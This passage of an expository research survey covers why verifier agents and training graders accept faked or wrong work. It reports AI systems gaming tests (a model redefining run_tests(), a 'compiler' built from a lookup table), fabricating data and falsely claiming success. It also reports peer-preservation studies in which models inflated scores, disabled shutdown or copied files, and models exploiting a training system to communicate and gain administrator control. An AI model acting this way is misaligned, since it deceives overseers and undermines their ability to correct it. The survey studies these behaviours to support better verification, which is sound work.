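Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Some proponents argued that this would also make testing cheaper, because testers could assume that two versions were right if they agreed, instead of working out the correct outputs themselves.

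Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

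Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

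One of the shared faults was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. More than one student checked whether the angle was zero and forgot that it is 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the written requirements, which engineers had already debugged in an earlier experiment.

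They limited their conclusion to this one problem and said that N-version programming could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method did not welcome the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models, run in five coding products, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. More than half of these 48 programs never failed on the million inputs, but two or more failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

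Most of the shared failures involved deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is far larger than it needs to be. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

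Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. A majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

The remaining failures closely match what shared errors would produce. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. If these 18 all failed on the same 419, a random group of three would have a 31% chance of containing at least two of them. The average group would then fail on 0.31 × 419, or about 131 inputs, which is what the researchers measured. Voting appears to have removed nearly all the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

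### Language models choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models on multiple-choice questions and finds that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the companies had announced no connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong. This may partly explain why, in the study of command-line tasks described earlier, GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of GPT-5.5's mistakes than a much weaker model did.

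In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote provides no way to identify which model is right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for predictions of real events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

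These figures somewhat overstate how similarly the models reason. A multiple-choice question has few wrong answers, so models will sometimes choose the same one by chance. Similarly, when a surprising event happens, every forecaster who considered it unlikely is wrong. Checking an answer also differs from producing one, because a verifier may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself. Even so, a verifier from a different company is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

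### How often verifiers accept wrong work

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured how verifiers perform in teams. Developers often assign roles only through instructions, so an agent called the verifier may still be able to rewrite the code. TeamBench runs each agent in a separate container, an isolated environment that gives it only the files and tools for its role:

- The planner reads the full requirements but cannot change or run the code.
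- The worker edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief and what the planner tells it.
- The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the worker's test logs, then approves or rejects the work. It cannot run anything itself.

A program called the grader, which the agents cannot influence, then marks the work correct or incorrect. The benchmark has 851 task templates, 650 of them from real bug reports.

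To study verifiers, Kim and colleagues assigned three small models to the three roles in every possible way. Each of the 27 combinations attempted 25 tasks three times, for 2,025 runs in all. Of these, 1,083 ended with a verdict from the verifier. The grader failed the work in 778 of those runs, and the verifier had approved 384 (49.4%) of the failures.

The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule to show how confident a reader who starts at 50% should be that the work is correct after learning that the verifier approved it.

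| Verifier | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected | Reader's confidence after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 51% |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49%) | 20 of 305 (7%) | 65% |

Gemini 3 Flash approved 81% of correct work and 77% of wrong work, so its approval was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Rejections were far more reliable. Of the 414 pieces of work that the three models rejected, 95% were wrong. Similarly, when agents run their own tests, a failure is more reliable evidence than a pass.

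The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. Counting these as rejections of wrong work reduces the false acceptance rate to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. This rate better estimates how often a whole system approves wrong work, if the system treats a missing verdict as a rejection. Approvals are no more trustworthy under this count, since 384 of the 669 (57%) were still for wrong work.

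Some of these apparent mistakes may have been grader errors. On a subset of tasks whose graders had passed an audit, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%. The models were also small, and a verifier should do better if it can run the program instead of only reading about it.

### Approving, echoing and rewriting

Kim and colleagues found three patterns in the false acceptances. Some verifiers, most often Claude Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the worker's evidence. Others repeated the worker's statement that the task was complete without comparing it with the requirements, which was most common with Gemini 3 Flash. Still others tried to edit the code instead of judging it. If a verifier succeeds in editing the code, it becomes a second worker, and the final version has had no independent check.

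The researchers also compared teams in which the containers enforced each agent's role with teams that were only told their roles. The first group solved 40.5% of tasks and the second 42.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. But verifiers with only instructions tried to edit the worker's code 256 times, compared with 72 times when the containers enforced the roles. In many of the teams with only instructions, the verifier was also trying to do the worker's job, which the success rates alone don't reveal.

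Enforcement hardly changed the overall share of steps that broke a role's rules. Workers made their own plans more often under enforcement (416 times, up from 261), perhaps because they had less information.

### When a team beats a single agent

In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash played every role on 155 tasks. On a 100-point scale, the full team scored only half a point more than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the verifier raised the team's score by 5.5 points, while removing the planner lowered it by 2.4.

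The average hides large differences between tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth, but 7 to 10 points lower on the rest.

Kim and colleagues describe a task on which the team helped, which was to fix a broken build that combined three programming languages. The files could be arranged in several plausible ways, and only the requirements specified the right one. The planner passed that arrangement on to the worker, which followed it, and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. The team got full marks, while a single agent got 45%.

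The verifier made the result worse on a bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites. It asked for an extra precaution after reading a promising fix, and the worker overcorrected and broke an existing test. The same team without a verifier scored higher.

The pattern by difficulty is probably weaker than it looks. The researchers grouped the tasks by the single agent's score, so the lowest group includes tasks on which that agent was unlucky, and almost any second attempt at those would look like an improvement. The highest group also includes some lucky runs that a second attempt would be unlikely to match.

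Teamwork also may not explain the gains. On the benchmark's main list of 90 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 7.8% alone and 27.8% in a team. A single Sonnet agent with no planner or verifier also solved 27.8% when it saw only the short brief. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of coordination, which has to be tested separately.

Human verifiers also approved work that the grader failed. In a pilot study with 18 people, 11 teams of three took the same roles as the agents. The verifier approved the work in all 11 teams, and the grader passed none of it. The typical team still met 83% of the criteria, and one test may have failed because of how the researchers reran it. When one person worked with two agents, the typical session lasted three minutes. The person approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, and the grader passed four.

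### Evidence that nobody acts on

Verifiers often check something easier than what the user wanted. Cemri and colleagues, who described the chess program that nobody had tested against the rules of chess, sorted the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. They call this classification MAST. Three of the types concern verification:

| Type of failure | Share of all recorded failures |
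|---|---|
| The team stops too early | 6.2% |
| Nobody checks the work, or the check is incomplete | 8.2% |
| Someone checks the work and gets it wrong | 9.1% |

Many of the verifiers checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, although they were instructed to check thoroughly. Systems with verifiers still generally had fewer failures than systems without them. Adding a step to ChatDev that compared the program with the task's overall aim raised its success rate by 15.6%. This seems to conflict with TeamBench, where removing the verifier helped, but the verifiers in the two systems had different jobs and tools. The MAST results also come mostly from older models such as GPT-4o.

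In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to see whether the agents already had the information they needed. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), agents had this evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19.

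One of the 19 involved a search for gyms within a certain distance of a place. The verifier noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified anyway.

Mistakes typically entered before a fifth of the run was over. In a quarter of the runs, the original mistake was a fabrication, such as a search result that the agent had never obtained. In 10 runs, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or different version of the user's question. A verifier in such a team may correctly confirm that the answer fits the question the team was given, so checking within the team cannot remove the shared misunderstanding.

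Someone or something noticed a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next step, but it kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Another agent flagged the problem in only three runs. More often, the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator flagged it.

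Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general. A team that acts on contradicting evidence is more likely to succeed, and successful runs are not in the sample. Contradicting evidence is also easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed. Claude read and labelled every trace according to written rules, and the researchers have not measured how well its labels agree with those of people. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so they reflect older models.

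### How a claim comes to be called verified

A team can turn a guess into a "verified" fact without any agent saying something it knows to be false. In the invoice team, it could happen like this:

1. The first agent writes, "The server timed out. I created 20 sample invoices and their expected totals."
2. The second agent writes, "The parser's results match the expected totals for all 20 invoices." This is true, but the word "sample" has gone.
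3. The verifier reads the test log, sees 20 matching pairs of numbers, and writes, "Verified: all 20 invoice totals are correct."
4. The orchestrator tells the user, "Invoice totals verified."

The verifier checked that the parser's totals matched the expected ones. By the end, "verified" seems to apply to the invoices themselves, which nobody checked. An orchestrator that relays its subagents' claims can broaden the word's meaning further, but here most of the broadening happened before the orchestrator wrote anything.

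*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes this kind of error in its classification of failures among agents that cannot see each other's information. It lists "filing on unchecked corroboration" as one type and "detection without consequence", which describes the gym verifier, as another.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which several forecasting agents worked in a fixed order, each using the previous one's output. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Letting agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. In another case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

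Verifiers may also be swayed by a verdict they have already seen. In a separate part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge 285 runs, once with the grader's verdict visible and once without it. Agreement among the models, corrected for chance, fell from 0.74 to 0.07 when the researchers hid the verdict. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of the runs when it could see the verdict and 53% when it could not. Following the grader was reasonable, since the grader was usually right. A worker's announcement that "all tests pass" could sway a verifier in the same way, even though the verifier would have much less reason to trust it, but the experiment did not test this.

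Kim and colleagues suggest that verifiers be required to give evidence for their verdicts. In the invoice example, the verifier would have to write, "I compared 20 totals in the test log with expected totals supplied by the first agent." This is less convenient than "verified", but it shows the next reader what is still unchecked.

### Whether verifiers favour other agents

So far, the verifiers had no apparent incentive to pass the work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* examines what happens when a bad mark would harm another agent. The researchers gave models ordinary jobs, such as grading an agent's answers, along with documents showing that they had worked with this agent before. The answers were poor enough to fail, and failing meant the agent would be shut down.

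Some models gave the agent a better score than it deserved. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in some cases a model appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and changed the scores when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions had not mentioned protecting the other agent.

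All eight models tested showed some form of this behaviour, which the researchers call peer-preservation. Besides altering scores, models disabled the shutdown procedure or copied the other agent's files to a different server. The effect was stronger when the other agent had been cooperative, but also appeared when that agent had been difficult to work with. The highest rate for any of these behaviours was 99%, which is not a typical rate of score inflation.

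An independent replication with five of the models found the same general pattern, including the stronger effect for cooperative partners, though for some models the size of the effect differed considerably from the original results. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a bad mark. Models protected the person about as often as they protected the agent, which suggests that they were reluctant to harm whoever they were grading, rather than especially loyal to other AI systems.

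In ordinary checking, unlike in these experiments, a worker whose parser is rejected usually tries again, and no agent is shut down. The verifier may also know nothing about the worker except its code. TeamBench's verifiers approved half of the wrong work even though the worker faced no threat, so careless checking is enough to explain most failures in normal teams.

The experiments are more relevant to teams that keep long-term records of how agents have worked together, or that replace agents with low scores. In these teams, a verifier's mark could depend on the consequences for the worker as well as the quality of the work. A developer can probably reduce this risk by not telling the verifier who did the work or what would follow from a bad mark.

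### Catching invented data

A second agent can recognise invented data if it sees where the data came from. The gym verifier noticed that the distances were simulated but approved them anyway. In the audit of AI-written research described earlier, a model caught far more of the flawed projects when it could read the logs and code as well as the paper.

Wang and colleagues considered which safeguards could have caught the mistakes in their 95 failed runs. The most promising was an independent judge that would read the evidence the worker had ignored. It could have caught the mistake in 70 of the runs, but Claude estimated that figure while labelling the traces, and nobody has rerun the teams with such a judge. For many of the fabrications, the most direct safeguard was a simpler rule that the team may not store any claim without a source.

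A verifier for the invoice team could use the same approach. It would need the first agent's trace, which shows the timeout and the agent writing the twenty files, and a rule that invoices without a source fail the check.

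## How training rewards the appearance of success

A verifier that accepts invented invoices lets one bad result through. During training, the same mistake also changes the model, because developers use scores to decide which behaviour to strengthen and which to weaken. A model can therefore learn to produce convincing reports without anyone intending it.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a program, such as a set of tests or another model. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If r is the score of one attempt, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the attempt's "advantage" is

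A = (r − r̄) / σ

Training makes the steps of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and the steps of one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the invoice task while the supplier's server is down, and the grader reads only the final report. In two of four attempts, the model reports that the server did not respond, and scores 0. In the other two, it makes up invoices, reports that all tests pass, and scores 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the honest attempts have an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Training then makes the model more likely to make up invoices and less likely to report the failure.

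A grader that ran the model's own tests would give the same scores, because those tests do pass. If the grader scores real and faked success the same, training cannot favour the real one. It will tend to favour whichever the model can produce more reliably, and on a hard task that may be the fake. Once every attempt is a fake that scores 1, all the advantages are zero, so training does not move the model back towards real success.

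Human graders can make the same mistake. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to hover in front of the ball instead, which fooled the person watching.

### A model that could replace its own tests

Researchers studied this kind of learning in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave it programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate each answer. They did not mention that an answer could replace this function by defining its own with the same name.

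To find out what the model had learned, they also ran its code against the full set of true tests. They counted an answer as reward hacking only if it failed those tests but passed the function the model had written.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole in every run the researchers observed, usually after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers were reward hacks, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the test function. Some replacements returned without testing anything. Others contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's output, or printed values instead of checking them.

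The researchers then added monitors to flag suspected hacks during training, and either subtracted points from flagged answers or left them out of the training update. With a monitor that used the true tests, subtracting points kept hacking at about 0%, and leaving answers out kept it at 0.9%. The models trained in these two ways became better at programming than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain.

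Developers rarely have a perfect monitor, but imperfect ones helped too. One was a probe, a small program that detects signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time, but subtracting points when it flagged hacking prevented hacking in all three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the written answers, was right about half the time but caught most of the hacks. Penalties based on its judgments gave some protection, though the model being trained learned less programming. When the researchers left out the answers Haiku flagged instead of penalizing them, hacking became dominant in two of three runs.

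The size of the penalty also matters. A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for the right format. A hack that the monitor caught lost the 3 points and kept the 0.5. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack therefore earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more reward whenever the model could not solve the problem, and in one run hacking came to dominate. A penalty above about 3.3 points would have made hacking the worse choice here. But larger penalties also take more reward away from honest answers that a monitor flags by mistake.

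The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that they want it to hack, then removing that instruction afterwards. They hoped the model would learn to hack only on request. The method gave modest protection, which varied greatly between runs. Rogero reports more success at Anthropic, where researchers aimed to stop hacking from leading to other bad behaviour, such as deception and sabotage.

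### Why some habits spread

The loophole spread slowly at first, and a short calculation explains why. Let p be the share of attempts that contain a habit, and d the average score of attempts with the habit minus the average score of those without it. The habit's growth in a training step is roughly proportional to its covariance with the score:

Cov(habit, score) = p × (1 − p) × d

For the same d, a habit that appears in 0.09% of attempts grows about a hundred times more slowly than one that appears in 10%. A habit that never appears cannot grow, however much reward it would bring.

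*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, on small language models. In one toy experiment, the quality of an answer determined its reward, but a separate trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common.

Something similar happened to Qwen3-4B when the researchers left full hacks out of training. Correct answers that needlessly replaced the test function still earned full marks, so the model replaced it more and more often. In a more visible case, according to Rogero, OpenAI rewarded a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on such answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

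Developers may be able to predict some of this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, helped predict how common it would become. The report's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 training runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A developer could, for example, measure before training how often a model invents missing data, and check whether the grader scores those attempts higher.

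Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general method, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find and remove the pressure that produces an unwanted trait, instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. Replacing run_tests() earns reward only on tasks with that loophole, while working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward on almost any task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes the second habit more likely, even if it starts out very rare. This is still a hypothesis about real training.

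### Gaming the grader or pursuing the wrong goal

A model that fakes success may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and deliver it, a behavior researchers call reward-seeking. Or it may have learned a goal that coincided with high scores in training, without representing the grader. In a well-known example of a wrongly learned goal, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that agents often show unintended goals of this kind in unfamiliar settings.

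The two explanations predict different behavior if the agent's beliefs about the grader change. Suppose an invoice agent came to believe that graders reward a frank list of missing data. A reward-seeker would then admit that it had no invoices, while an agent that had only learned to make tests pass would keep inventing them.

Changing the instructions is not a reliable way to run this test. The agent might assume that users want whatever the grader wants, or recognise that someone is testing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the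 gap is

R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

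In another test, o3 had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

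The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. It became honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task.

This is good evidence of reward-seeking in o3, but other models may differ. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

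An experiment at Anthropic is harder to interpret. As *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes it, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated eagerly on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. This could be reward-seeking or a habit of cheating triggered by signs of grading. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary what the grader appears to reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, and not only whether a grader is present.

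Developers can respond to a wrongly learned goal by adding tasks on which wrong work passes the tests, and marking that work down. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded will also do well on the new tasks.

### How often models cheat

The figures collected in Rogero's September 2026 report vary widely with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. The research group Transluce looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring in ordinary coding conversations, and classed the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

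Instructions not to cheat made little difference in a 2025 test by the evaluator METR. The model hacked in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with one that included "Please do not cheat." When METR asked it to use methods that the task's designer probably intended, it hacked in 95% of runs.

Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Two of the studies Rogero cites found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found the opposite. Task difficulty has a clearer effect. Models that behave well on a standard task may start cheating on a harder version. In terms of the formula for how habits grow, one reason may be that honest work scores lower on harder tasks, which increases d, the advantage of cheating.

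Newer models appear to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated in more than 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 80% because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat.

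### When models write their own training tasks

Experts are too slow and expensive to write all the training tasks developers want, so some developers have models write them. A tester writes a task and its check, a solver attempts the task, and developers use the results to train one or both. The same model can play both roles, as in Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which a model proposes tasks and then solves them. Its reward for proposing tasks is based on its own learning progress, and a program can verify its reward for solving them.

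How the loop can go wrong depends on what earns the tester a reward. A tester rewarded when the solver passes can most easily succeed by writing trivial tests, while one rewarded when the solver fails does best by setting an impossible task or supplying a wrong answer key. Rewarding tasks that the solver passes only sometimes rules out both extremes, but it can still let wrong tests through.

Suppose the tester writes a task about an invoice for 1.250,00 and wrongly gives €1.25 as the answer. The solver answers €1.25 in half of its attempts and €1,250, the correct amount, in the other half. The 50% pass rate makes the task look ideal for training, but training on it pushes the solver towards the wrong answer. Once the solver always answers €1.25, the loop counts the skill as learned.

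A correct total from someone in accounts would reverse the rewards. Running the code is also an outside check, but it shows only what a program returns for 1.250,00, not what the supplier meant.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, measured how well agents write such tasks. Each agent received a benchmark task and records of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempting it. The agent then had 45 minutes to write a new task with its own check. The score multiplied three parts:

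score = validity × difficulty × coverage

Validity was 0 if the task had a serious defect, such as a check that never tested whether the answer was right. To look for this defect, the judge, Claude Opus 5, listed everything the check tested and crossed out every test that a neatly formatted file of wrong values would pass. Difficulty was 1 only if DeepSeek solved the task in one to four of six attempts. Coverage measured how well the task brought up the decisions DeepSeek had struggled with.

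None of the five agents scored above 20 out of 100, mainly because 75% to 85% of their tasks were not at the right difficulty. Among the tasks that were, all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max were valid. These agents may still write bad checks more often than this suggests, because a check that passes everything, or a task that nobody can solve, would usually fail the difficulty rule and so be left out of the validity figures.

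DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only agent writing tasks for itself. It hit the right difficulty most often, in 12 of 48 tasks, but only five of those were valid, and it had the lowest score. The researchers say an easy shortcut is to stay so close to the original task that the new one has about the same difficulty. Kimi K3's score rose from 18 to 54 when it had three hours instead of 45 minutes, mostly because it could try its drafts on DeepSeek, the target model, and adjust them. The researchers did not train a model on any of these tasks, so the study doesn't show how much the bad ones would have harmed one.

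### Dividing one reward among a team

When a team earns a single score, the training software has to assign credit to each agent. If every agent in the invoice team gets the full score, the agent that made up the invoices receives as much reward for a successful report as the one that wrote the parser.

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, compared ways of dividing the reward. Teams of three agents, all based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, discussed programming problems and wrote code. An even smaller model read the discussion and code and gave a score without seeing the true tests, which Park ran separately and did not use for training.

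Under one rule, all three agents received the team's score. Under another, the grader scored each agent directly. A third rule gave each agent only the difference it had made:

credit for agent i = team's score − team's score with agent i's contribution redone

If the team scored 0.8, and its score fell to 0.5 when the software regenerated one agent's contribution, that agent received 0.3. Park ran the training five times for each rule, then tested the teams on 50 new problems.

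| Training | Grader's score | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, everyone gets the team's score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, grader scores each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Team, credit for the difference made | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The grader was lenient with code that failed the tests, scoring it 0.61 on average, not far below the 0.73 for correct code. It gave one failed program 0.8 because the team had improved its code "through discussion and peer review".

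The small gap under the third rule is unlikely to be due to chance, though the higher true pass rate could be. The reason the rule worked is less clear, because it relies on the same easily fooled grader and would still reward an agent for raising the score with a persuasive message. The difference in gap between the single agent and the ordinary team could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that teamwork by itself increases gaming. Park tested only one pair of small models on short programming problems.

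Rogero describes a possible case of training rewarding joint cheating on a larger scale. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. The company discovered this in July, after the system crashed, then closed the security holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero attributes this to training that had rewarded cooperation in finding exploits. The timing fits that explanation, but there was no comparison run in which the same models trained without the holes.

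## Checking with tests and data the team did not make

The invoice team's tests and its verifier had the same weakness, because both relied on evidence from the agents. The company could get better evidence by asking the supplier for some real invoices, having someone in accounts work out the totals, and keeping both from the agents until they finish. The invoices and totals would be a held-out test, meaning one that the agents can't see or change while they work.

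### What the difference between two scores measures

Visible tests remain useful alongside hidden ones, because the difference between the two scores is informative. Let s_v be the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_h the share of hidden ones. The visible score estimates E_Q[c], the pass rate on the team's own check and inputs. If the hidden inputs resemble real ones and their expected answers are right, the hidden score estimates E_P[t], the rate at which the program is correct in use. So

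s_v − s_h ≈ E_Q[c] − E_P[t] = input gap + check gap

The report gap is missing because both scores come from running the tests, whatever the team says about them.

Also running the team's own check on the hidden inputs separates the two gaps. For the team that checked only whether its parser returned a number, this run would give 95%, so 5 of the 40 points come from the input gap and 35 from the check gap.

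A small hidden set gives only a rough estimate. If a parser is right on 60% of real invoices, its score on 20 of them will typically be off by about 11 points, and on 100 of them by about 5. Twenty would still be plenty to show that the parser does worse on real invoices if it had scored 98% on made-up ones.

### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 programming tasks. The tasks ranged from a reader for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature, while the hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests separately checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, but a hidden test might need all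 three in one query. The specification said that users would combine features, and a reference program passed every test, so the hidden tests were fair and possible to pass.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. With Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the score on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. The gap between the two scores tended to be wider for weaker models and larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the relationship was loose.

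Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Deliberate cheating was rare. In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table, and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search software selected the table because its visible score was higher.

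Some of the gap is honest failure, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they added visible tests of combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once it had the right feedback, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. A gap of zero does not by itself show that a program works, since some compilers that did not work at all had one.

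Hidden tests can also reveal a kind of input that the developers left out. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject but this one accepted. The standard tests had covered only valid programs.

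### From 90 on the examples to 9.9 on unseen cases

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each of the ten tasks came with written requirements and two example cases for testing the work. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements that the instructions stated but the examples left out.

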